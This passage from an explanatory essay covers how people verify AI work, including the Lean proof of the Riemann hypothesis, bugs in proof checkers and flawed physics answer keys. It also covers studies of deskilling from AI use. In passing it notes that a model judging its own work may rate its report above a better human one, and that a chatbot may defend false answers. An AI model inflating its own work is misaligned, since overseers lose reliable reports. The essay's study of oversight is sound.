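4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the last two steps. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the 62-gigabyte exported proof and instructions for checking it. One checking program, nanoda, took 28 minutes on a powerful machine, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

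Interpreting some of the results required knowing that a checker that stops without reaching a verdict has not found a mistake. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one of the definitions in the proof. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled and that two checking programs found no errors. He also searched the source files for hidden assumptions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking this version the next day, and all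 six checking programs he used accepted it.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. The results came from the checking programs, not from asking Claude whether its own proof was right, which would not have been verification. Both mathematicians also published what others needed to run those programs without Claude.

### What people still have to read

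The computer settled whether the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. People still had to judge the statement, its definitions and the axioms themselves.

In Lean, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a couple of lines. For every complex number *s*, if zeta of *s* is 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. A reader has to know that Lean counts 0 as a natural number, which explains the *n* + 1, and that it gives the zeta function a value at 1, where the function is normally undefined.

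People wrote this statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a version that was easier to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement, and it came out 16 months before Alpöge's proof.

A statement that looks right can be wrong. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean that allows any natural numbers is false, because *a*, *b* and *c* could all be 0.

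Other theorems need far more reading. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the list's exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list. But if a mistake in the definitions made the theorem too easy, the proof would still pass the machine check.

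Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code, by Xena's count. In about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The axioms matter because Lean lets people add new ones, so someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by declaring it an axiom. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, and Alpöge's depends only on the three standard ones. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) compares Lean's logic with standard set theory plus an assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sizes. For a broad class of statements about numbers and sets of numbers, the two systems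 prove exactly the same things. A mathematician who doubts the assumption about cardinals can't resolve that doubt by running the checker again, but could ask whether a given proof needs the assumption.

### Bugs in the checkers

The checking program may also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, another checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that they accepted it because of two unrelated bugs, one in each program. A third checker had the same bug as Lean's because its author had copied that part of Lean's design.

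Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned the value of a second checker. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had helped find several more bugs in Lean's checker, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. So a second checker can help if it is up to date and independently written.

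Joachim Breitner wanted a checker that came with a proof that it could never accept a false theorem. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how he began work on what became con-leche, one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof of its consistency under Breitner's close supervision.

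Lean's official checker verified con-leche's consistency proof, so confidence in con-leche is not completely independent of that checker. A bug in the software that turns its code into a running program could also make con-leche give wrong results. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

### Whether people have to be able to read a proof

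This dispute is older than Lean. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko compared the computer's part in the four-colour proof to an experiment. He thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and follow every step. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, published the same year, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticised the idea of proving computer programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. They thought a long, dull verification of a program deserved less confidence because nobody would examine it this way.

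They also pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do. Someone has to turn this idea into a formal specification, and no formal proof can confirm that the specification matches the idea. The same is true of theorem statements in Lean.

Their main argument looks weaker after the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities were fully confident in the proof within a day, on good evidence, although nobody had read it. Human reading isn't always reliable. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it 11 years later.

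De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could reply that this confidence was social too. It depended on the experts who vetted Mathlib's statement, the dozens of people who compiled the code, and everyone who had looked for bugs in Lean. But these people examined the statement and the checkers, and didn't need to read the proof. Most of their work will also support confidence in the next theorem.

The kind of social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described has also begun. By 22 November Rubinstein had written, with help from three AI systems, a 265-page draft guide to the proof. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other claims but does not fully prove any of them. Until someone completes an account like this, mathematicians will know that the hypothesis is true but have no readable explanation of why.

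### Answers that come without a certificate

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce formal proofs, which a computer can check. Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture about how densely spheres can be packed, then worked with others for years to turn the proof into a formal one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that this took about 20 person-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken AI 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

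Checking the largest proofs can still require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

The answers to most questions cannot be formally proved. Testers usually compare an AI's answers with experts' answers, but this becomes unreliable when the AI makes fewer mistakes than the experts.

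*TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) describes a test of 50 research problems in theoretical physics. The solutions had not been published, so models could not have memorised them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. But several answers marked wrong were right, and the mistakes were in the physicists' own solutions. The model's final score was 98%, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

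Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, was most struck that the model stood by its answers. That alone would be weak evidence that they were correct, since a chatbot can defend a false answer just as firmly. The important fact was that the physicists could examine the disputed solutions and find the mistakes.

Suppose an AI gets 2% of questions wrong and the answer key gets 8% wrong, but never the same questions. They will disagree on 10% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in four out of five of those cases. A tester who always trusts the key will think the AI is right only 90% of the time.

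Older physics tests had worse problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) asked specialists to review six of them. Most of the supposedly wrong answers they examined were due to incorrect reference solutions, unclear questions or bad grading. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that only 12 of 250 such answers contained real physics errors. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one test rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because reviewing answers marked wrong can't reveal wrong answers marked right.

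All these problems have definite answers, but much professional work doesn't. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) says that models working on longer research projects still make inconsistent choices, forget what they have already established and often struggle to see what to do next.

Physicists who disagree with an AI about a calculation can compare the two versions line by line until they find the first difference. Two people who disagree about which finding in a report matters most may not be able to trace their disagreement to a particular line, so they need enough experience of the subject to judge.

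### When another AI can check

An AI checker is most useful when it reports a specific fault that people can confirm. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres says readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours. A specialist might need months to search all 940 pages for a mistake, but could examine one suspect step much sooner.

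A report of a fault can even include the means to verify it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to a short proof of a contradiction, which anyone could run. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

If the second AI finds no fault, people have only its word for that, so they need to know what share of faults it usually finds. Suppose 10% of an AI's reports contain a serious error. If the second AI finds 80% of these errors and raises no false alarms, a report that passes still has a 2.2% chance of containing one. If it has many of the same blind spots as the first AI and finds only 30%, the chance is 7.2%. Different models often make the same mistakes, so a catch rate measured on human errors may overstate how many AI errors the second AI will find. People can measure the rate better by testing the second AI on AI-written reports with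 known errors.

Using the same model as both author and judge is even riskier. If a model rates its own report above a better one by a person, using it to choose between them will make the final result worse. The model could still help find arithmetic errors or missing sources, because people can confirm these without relying on its judgment of quality.

The patient with the two medicines could ask a second chatbot to find a warning in either leaflet that the first one overlooked, rather than ask whether the first one was right. If the second chatbot points to a line about kidney disease, the patient can read that line and ring the pharmacist. If it finds nothing, the patient has learned little unless someone has measured how often it misses such warnings.

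## Evidence on whether using AI weakens skills

A second chatbot can point out a warning about kidney disease, but a pharmacist is needed to judge how much the warning matters. People who use AI every day might slowly lose this kind of judgement, and people who train with AI might never acquire it. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from colonoscopy, mathematics and programming.

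### Deskilling and never-skilling

Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of use. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability because a tool does the work from the start. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that deskilling is fairly easy to see because a doctor's results get worse. A trainee who has always worked with an image reader has no earlier results for comparison, so to detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare such trainees with others who learned without the tool.

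A low score just after someone loses access to an AI doesn't by itself show either problem. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates the immediate cost of removing a tool from the effect of past use on later performance. Suppose three groups can each tell true news stories from false ones 60% of the time. For a month, one group checks stories with an AI, another checks them without one, and another does something unrelated. At the end of the month, the AI users score 85% with the AI and 63% without it, so the cost of removing the tool is 22 points. Some weeks later, everyone judges new stories without AI:

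| What people did for a month | Later score without AI |
|---|---|
| Checked stories with an AI | 63% |
| Checked stories without an AI | 70% |
| Something unrelated | 60% |

The AI users scored 7 points lower than the people who practised alone and 3 points higher than those who didn't practise. Nobody lost any skill, but the AI users learned less than they could have. Many studies of AI and skill compare AI users only with people who practised alone, so a lower score may reflect less learning rather than lost skill.

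### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. At the end of 2021, the centres installed an AI image reader that turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, following a random schedule.

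In the three months before they started using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The margin of error for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%.

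However, other things besides the AI changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022. This let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and endoscopists found adenomas much less often in younger people. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only by splitting patients into under 60 and 60 or over. But more of the later patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate because men tend to have more adenomas.

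*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other objections. The study had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking at the bowel wall, which affects how much they find. The endoscopists also found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as before (about 0.06 per examination in both periods). If they had lost skill, they might have found fewer of these too. But advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a small loss of skill could affect the detection of smaller ones first.

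The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days when the image reader was on. This was higher than on days without it, but lower than the 28.4% they found before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefits of AI, because using it on some days could make doctors worse on the comparison days. But the same figures could also arise if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the AI helped a little. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is also small enough to be due to chance.

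Even if the AI caused the fall, the endoscopists are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes around the image less when an AI was marking polyps. That habit might disappear after doctors stop using the AI, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't test whether the endoscopists recovered.

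In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their effort to other tasks. An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend more time exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each polyp. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. The study didn't measure these other tasks, so it can't show whether the endoscopists got better at them. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a source of hypotheses and asked for better trials.

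### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
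|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Some of the inexperienced group's improvement seems to have lasted mostly because the mix of endoscopists changed. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all three had found fewer polyps than average at the start. After allowing for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so they don't rule out a modest loss.

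The Norwegian and Polish results may differ for several reasons. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm might fade once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The Norwegian figures also leave out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so they wouldn't show a decline in finding those.

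The Norwegian study provides less evidence about never-skilling. The inexperienced endoscopists had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first. They might have improved more in that time without AI, but the study had no comparison group of trainees who never used it. Pedersen and colleagues mention earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 examinations, so the endoscopists in this study may not have improved much more without AI.

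A Japanese study is closer in design to the Polish one because its endoscopists kept using AI for some examinations. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that had installed image readers in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it, all from 2021 to 2023. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who were good at finding adenomas at the start got better, and the others didn't change significantly.

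According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part, nearly three times as many as in the Polish study. But the study wasn't randomised and covered only one hospital. Three more years of practice might have improved the better endoscopists even if AI had done their skills some harm.

The October review *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises nine studies in detail, including the Polish one but not the Norwegian or Japanese ones. It concludes that existing research doesn't establish how large any harm from relying on AI is, or how long it lasts. The Norwegian and Japanese studies make lasting deskilling look less likely, at least in endoscopists who use AI for a few months or years. The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible with a temporary lapse in attention on days without AI, though the Japanese study shows no sign of one.

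### Accountants who forgot routine tasks

The loss may take much longer to appear. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, published in June 2026, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who researches information systems. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system, which didn't involve AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

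This is deskilling in the full sense, because the accountants had once known how to do the work and no longer could. Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, the accountants had gone years without practice. They also had to remember procedures, while the endoscopists had to stay alert. The case concerns one group, so it doesn't show how common such forgetting is. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so nobody has yet been able to study a decade of chatbot use.

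### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects people who are learning something new. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. They could all read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution.

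Everyone then took a quiz without AI. As Scientific American reports, the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The AI group had not been significantly faster at the work before the quiz, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

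They also used the recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
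| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The differences are large, but the groups are tiny, and the 86% score comes from only two people. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio or quicker to understand it. They scored about the same as people who had no AI, so the table suggests that some ways of using AI do little harm to learning, but not that they are better than working alone.

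Errors may explain part of the gap. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical AI user only one. Some of these errors forced people to work out how Trio handles waiting tasks, which the quiz tested.

This is evidence of never-skilling over about an hour. It doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up with more practice, or how much either group remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to stop and learn. Someone who needed Trio for their job might have used the AI more carefully.

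### Fractions, hints and answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In one trial, people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some could use a chatbot for the first 12, and it already had the solutions, so they could just type "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and left them to do the last three alone. The other trials had a similar design, though one used reading questions. The table shows how people did on the final questions.

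| Trial | Correct after using AI | Correct with no AI throughout | Skipped after using AI | Skipped with no AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could solve three without understanding fractions, so the AI group may have kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the next trial, the researchers excluded people based on a test everyone took before the chatbot appeared. The gap in correct answers fell from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

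After that trial, people who had been given the chatbot said how they had used it:

| Main use of the chatbot | Share of people | Correct on the final problems |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had a chatbot, who got 77% right. One likely reason is that they still did much of the arithmetic, so they got practice that the others missed. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who get answers within seconds come to expect this, which makes working alone feel harder. And people who never get through a difficult problem by themselves don't find out that they can.

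But people weren't randomly assigned to ask for hints or answers. Those who ignored the chatbot did better than those who never had one, probably because they were more motivated or better at fractions to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had it. How much they improved was more closely related to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how often they asked for help. This too is a correlation, so it can't show that telling people to reason more would protect their skills.

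Liu and colleagues warn that the effects could build up over months or years, but they tested people within minutes, and adults don't forget fractions that quickly. The people without AI had more practice because they had just done the earlier problems themselves, while the others had just lost a tool they were relying on. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so it was easy to give up. The trials are good evidence of a short-term dip in performance and some evidence of a dip in effort, but not of a lasting loss of skill.

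### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for longer-term effects in ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, where students can paste the question into a chatbot and copy back the answer, with graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a graph on the screen and move parts of it.

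After ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on word problems, while their time on graph problems stayed stable. By late 2025, time on word problems had fallen by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders (about age ten). In supervised tests, where students couldn't easily use AI, time on word problems didn't fall.

To find out whether students were also learning less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at supervised college placement tests. ALEKS normally chooses questions based on a student's earlier answers, so they used only 6,698 answers to questions it had chosen without using earlier answers. Over 11 quarters, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 80% of the word problems right, this means they got about 75%. FutureEd's *Math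 Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a fall from about 80% to 60%, but that would mean the odds fell by more than 60%, not 25%.

The estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Rismanchian and colleagues also couldn't see which students had used AI. They argue that AI is the best explanation because the odds of a correct answer rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. This is strong evidence that students used AI in those tests, but weaker evidence that AI use caused the decline in the supervised ones. For instance, if students had become worse at reading, they would have done worse on word problems but not necessarily on graph problems, and they could still have used AI in the unsupervised tests.

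Other research makes AI a more plausible cause. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey, those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. According to Trattner, the study estimated that students who started using AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams, including entrance exams. The method assumes that students who started at different times would have made similar progress without AI, which may not be true.

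These studies are better evidence of lasting effects than a quiz straight after a task, because the exams came later and some covered months or years of work. They mostly suggest never-skilling. Many students seem to have finished their homework without learning the mathematics in it, and they didn't necessarily forget any they had once known.

### When AI improves learning

AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which students had limited time to learn unfamiliar material, find the relevant information, and show their understanding in writing and on tests. Those with access to AI learned more. Both groups spent the same amount of time on average, but the share spent writing was 5.3 percentage points lower in the AI group, and the share spent reading and searching for information was 4.4 points higher.

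This is consistent with the ALEKS results, because students on ALEKS could stop as soon as they had an answer. AI may improve learning when people use the time it saves to study, and reduce learning when they finish early instead. The effect may also depend on which part of the work they hand over. A history student who lets AI tidy their prose still has to read about history, but a student who pastes a word problem into AI may skip the only part of the exercise they would learn from.

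The design of the AI matters too. Bastani and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that guided students instead of giving them answers, which largely removed the harm to their exam results. FutureEd mentions other experiments in which AI tutors raised achievement by asking questions and withholding answers until students had reasoned through a problem. Rismanchian told FutureEd that using AI this way should make students spend longer on each problem, but students on ALEKS spent less time.

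Explanations can help people learn even when they aren't trying to study. Trattner describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which an AI recommended exercises. Afterwards, people made better decisions on their own if the AI had contrasted its recommendation with an alternative than if it had explained only its own choice. In another experiment, by Karny and colleagues, people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI help improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they showed no sign of having lost skill or learned anything.

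Earlier studies of office work found the same lack of learning. Shen and Tamkin describe one in which AI helped people with writing tasks such as performance reviews and welcome emails, but the people did no better on later tasks without it. In another, AI let consultants with no technical training do data science. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants could do the work only while they had it. People in these studies hadn't learned to do the work themselves, but they hadn't become worse at anything either.

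Results may also vary between subjects. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of AI in mathematics teaching that is updated as new studies appear, predicts that the effects will depend on the topic, how long students use the AI, and whether they work alone, together or with a teacher. For example, chatbots may help more with word problems than with geometry, where students have to work with shapes.

### Whether people become worse at checking

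Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task, not whether they could find mistakes in an AI's work. The two abilities overlap, since one way to check an answer is to work it out again. But a student may notice that an answer of minus four apples is wrong without being able to solve the word problem, or may be able to solve it but not look closely at an answer that seems reasonable.

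The colonoscopy studies tested only part of what an endoscopist needs to check the AI. They measured how well endoscopists find polyps without AI, which is the skill needed to catch a polyp the image reader has missed. Endoscopists also have to recognise when the image reader has drawn a box around healthy tissue, and none of the three studies measured whether they became better or worse at that. Years of looking at boxes could even improve this skill, especially if pathology reports show which boxes were wrong.

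Shen and Tamkin came closer to testing how well people could check an AI's work. Their quiz included questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, because people need this skill to supervise AI that writes programs. The gap between the groups was largest on these questions and smallest on questions about reading code, which is also part of checking. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, and with only 26 people in each group, some of the difference between types of question could be due to chance.

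Rani and colleagues tested checking more directly, in a four-week study of AI-assisted fact-checking that Trattner describes. People judged claims more accurately with the AI's help. But their accuracy before they got help in each session didn't detectably improve over the four weeks, and their accuracy on new claims immediately afterwards declined. The study had no group without AI, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom.

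Other evidence comes from what people say about their own abilities. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about how they solve problems. In the last survey, 74% consulted AI about difficult problems, and confidence in checking its answers to complex ones was only 59.1%. The paper treats such figures as signs that skills are eroding, but people can lose confidence without losing skill, for example because they notice more of the AI's mistakes. In a US survey cited by Scientific American, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills because of AI, which shows that the concern is common but not that it is justified.

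Trattner proposes an experiment that would measure checking skill better. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four activities:

- checking claims with an AI that gives its verdict first
- checking claims with an AI that shows the evidence and asks for their judgement before giving its own
- checking claims without AI
- doing something unrelated

After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Comparing the AI users with people who had practised alone would show whether using AI had reduced their learning, and by how much. To show that people had lost skill, researchers would also need to test them before the experiment. A similar trial with endoscopists could use recorded examinations in which the AI had missed some polyps and drawn boxes around healthy tissue, to test whether the endoscopists could catch both kinds of error.

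## How sensible individual deference could leave nobody able to check

A patient who takes a reliable chatbot's word about two medicines avoids the trouble of checking and will probably come to no harm. If nearly every patient does this, fewer people will practise answering such questions, and eventually fewer may be able to. The patient trusted the chatbot because it had done well in a test that somebody who knew pharmacology had to mark. Many sensible decisions to trust the chatbot could therefore leave too few people able to test it, and later patients would no longer have that reason to trust it.

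The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is rational to defer to an AI only if there is evidence that it is reliable.
2. That evidence comes, in the end, from people who can check the AI's answers without relying on it.
3. People keep the ability to check only by using it.
4. Anyone who defers instead of checking saves the effort, while the resulting loss of skill falls mostly on other people.
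5. So people who each defer sensibly can together leave nobody able to check, and then nobody has good grounds for deferring.

Anti-reductionists reject the first premise, but they still rely on people finding reasons to doubt the AI when it is wrong. People would seldom find such reasons if nobody could check what it says.

### Who bears the loss

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from benefiting. Street lighting is an example. The skill of checking AI is partly a public good. A pharmacologist who shows that a chatbot is wrong about a drug helps everyone who might have asked about it, including people who paid nothing.

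For the patient whose chatbot is right 99% of the time, a pharmacist's review costs $50 and saves only $40 on average, so it isn't worth buying. But suppose each review also keeps the pharmacist in practice and occasionally exposes an error that the developer then fixes, and that these benefits are worth $20 in total to a million strangers. The review is then worth $60 altogether, more than it costs, but the patient still has no reason to pay for it.

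This shows only that people will buy too few checks, and they may still buy some. Hospitals and insurers also pay for pharmacists' skills for their own reasons.

### Whether the evidence has to come from experts

People can sometimes tell from outcomes whether a source is reliable. A farmer who knows no meteorology can count how often the forecast was right, and could still do so if every meteorologist retired.

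Outcomes are harder to judge in medicine. Suppose that 1 in 4,000 patients has a serious bleed anyway, and that a combination of drugs doubles this to 1 in 2,000, a difference no doctor would notice. Researchers would need about 94,000 patients in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting it, and would have to make sure that the patients taking both drugs weren't sicker to begin with. They might need little pharmacology for this, but they would need statistics and honest records. A society that relies on outcomes may therefore need different experts, but it would still need experts.

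Computers can also do the checking, as they do with formal proofs. If one chatbot checks another's answers about medicines, though, someone has to find out how many mistakes the checker misses. A third chatbot could check the checker's work, but the series has to end with an outcome, a proof or a person. The second premise is therefore too strong. Society needs human checkers mainly for questions where errors don't show up in outcomes and answers don't come with a proof, and it needs people who can tell which questions these are.

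### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The premise about practice long predates chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are inefficient and unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they couldn't automate, often watching the machinery and taking over when it fails.

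Bainbridge argues that physical skills fade without use, so a once-skilled operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again, overshooting in both directions where a few adjustments used to be enough. This operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Diagnosing the fault takes knowledge that people develop only by acting on it and seeing what happens, and that they recall more easily if they use it often. Some people worried that the automated plants of the time relied on being monitored by people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

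Watching for faults isn't easy either. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a person has no obvious way to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task".

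Bainbridge was thinking of decisions that someone has to assess as the computer makes them. But checking is possible when an answer comes with a certificate, as a machine-checked proof does. The endoscopist's task is in between, because it is easier to judge the boxes the image reader draws than to spot what it misses.

The paper doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after a decade of automation fit its argument well, but the evidence on endoscopists is mixed.

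Checking may also need less skill than doing the work. *No, AI won't deskill students*, a 2026 essay, points out that a football coach is often a mediocre player and that a good editor may be unable to write a novel. Writing proofs is one way to learn to judge them, but students could also learn by judging other people's proofs and having someone correct their judgments. This is a good objection to the assumption that people who stop writing code will lose the ability to review it.

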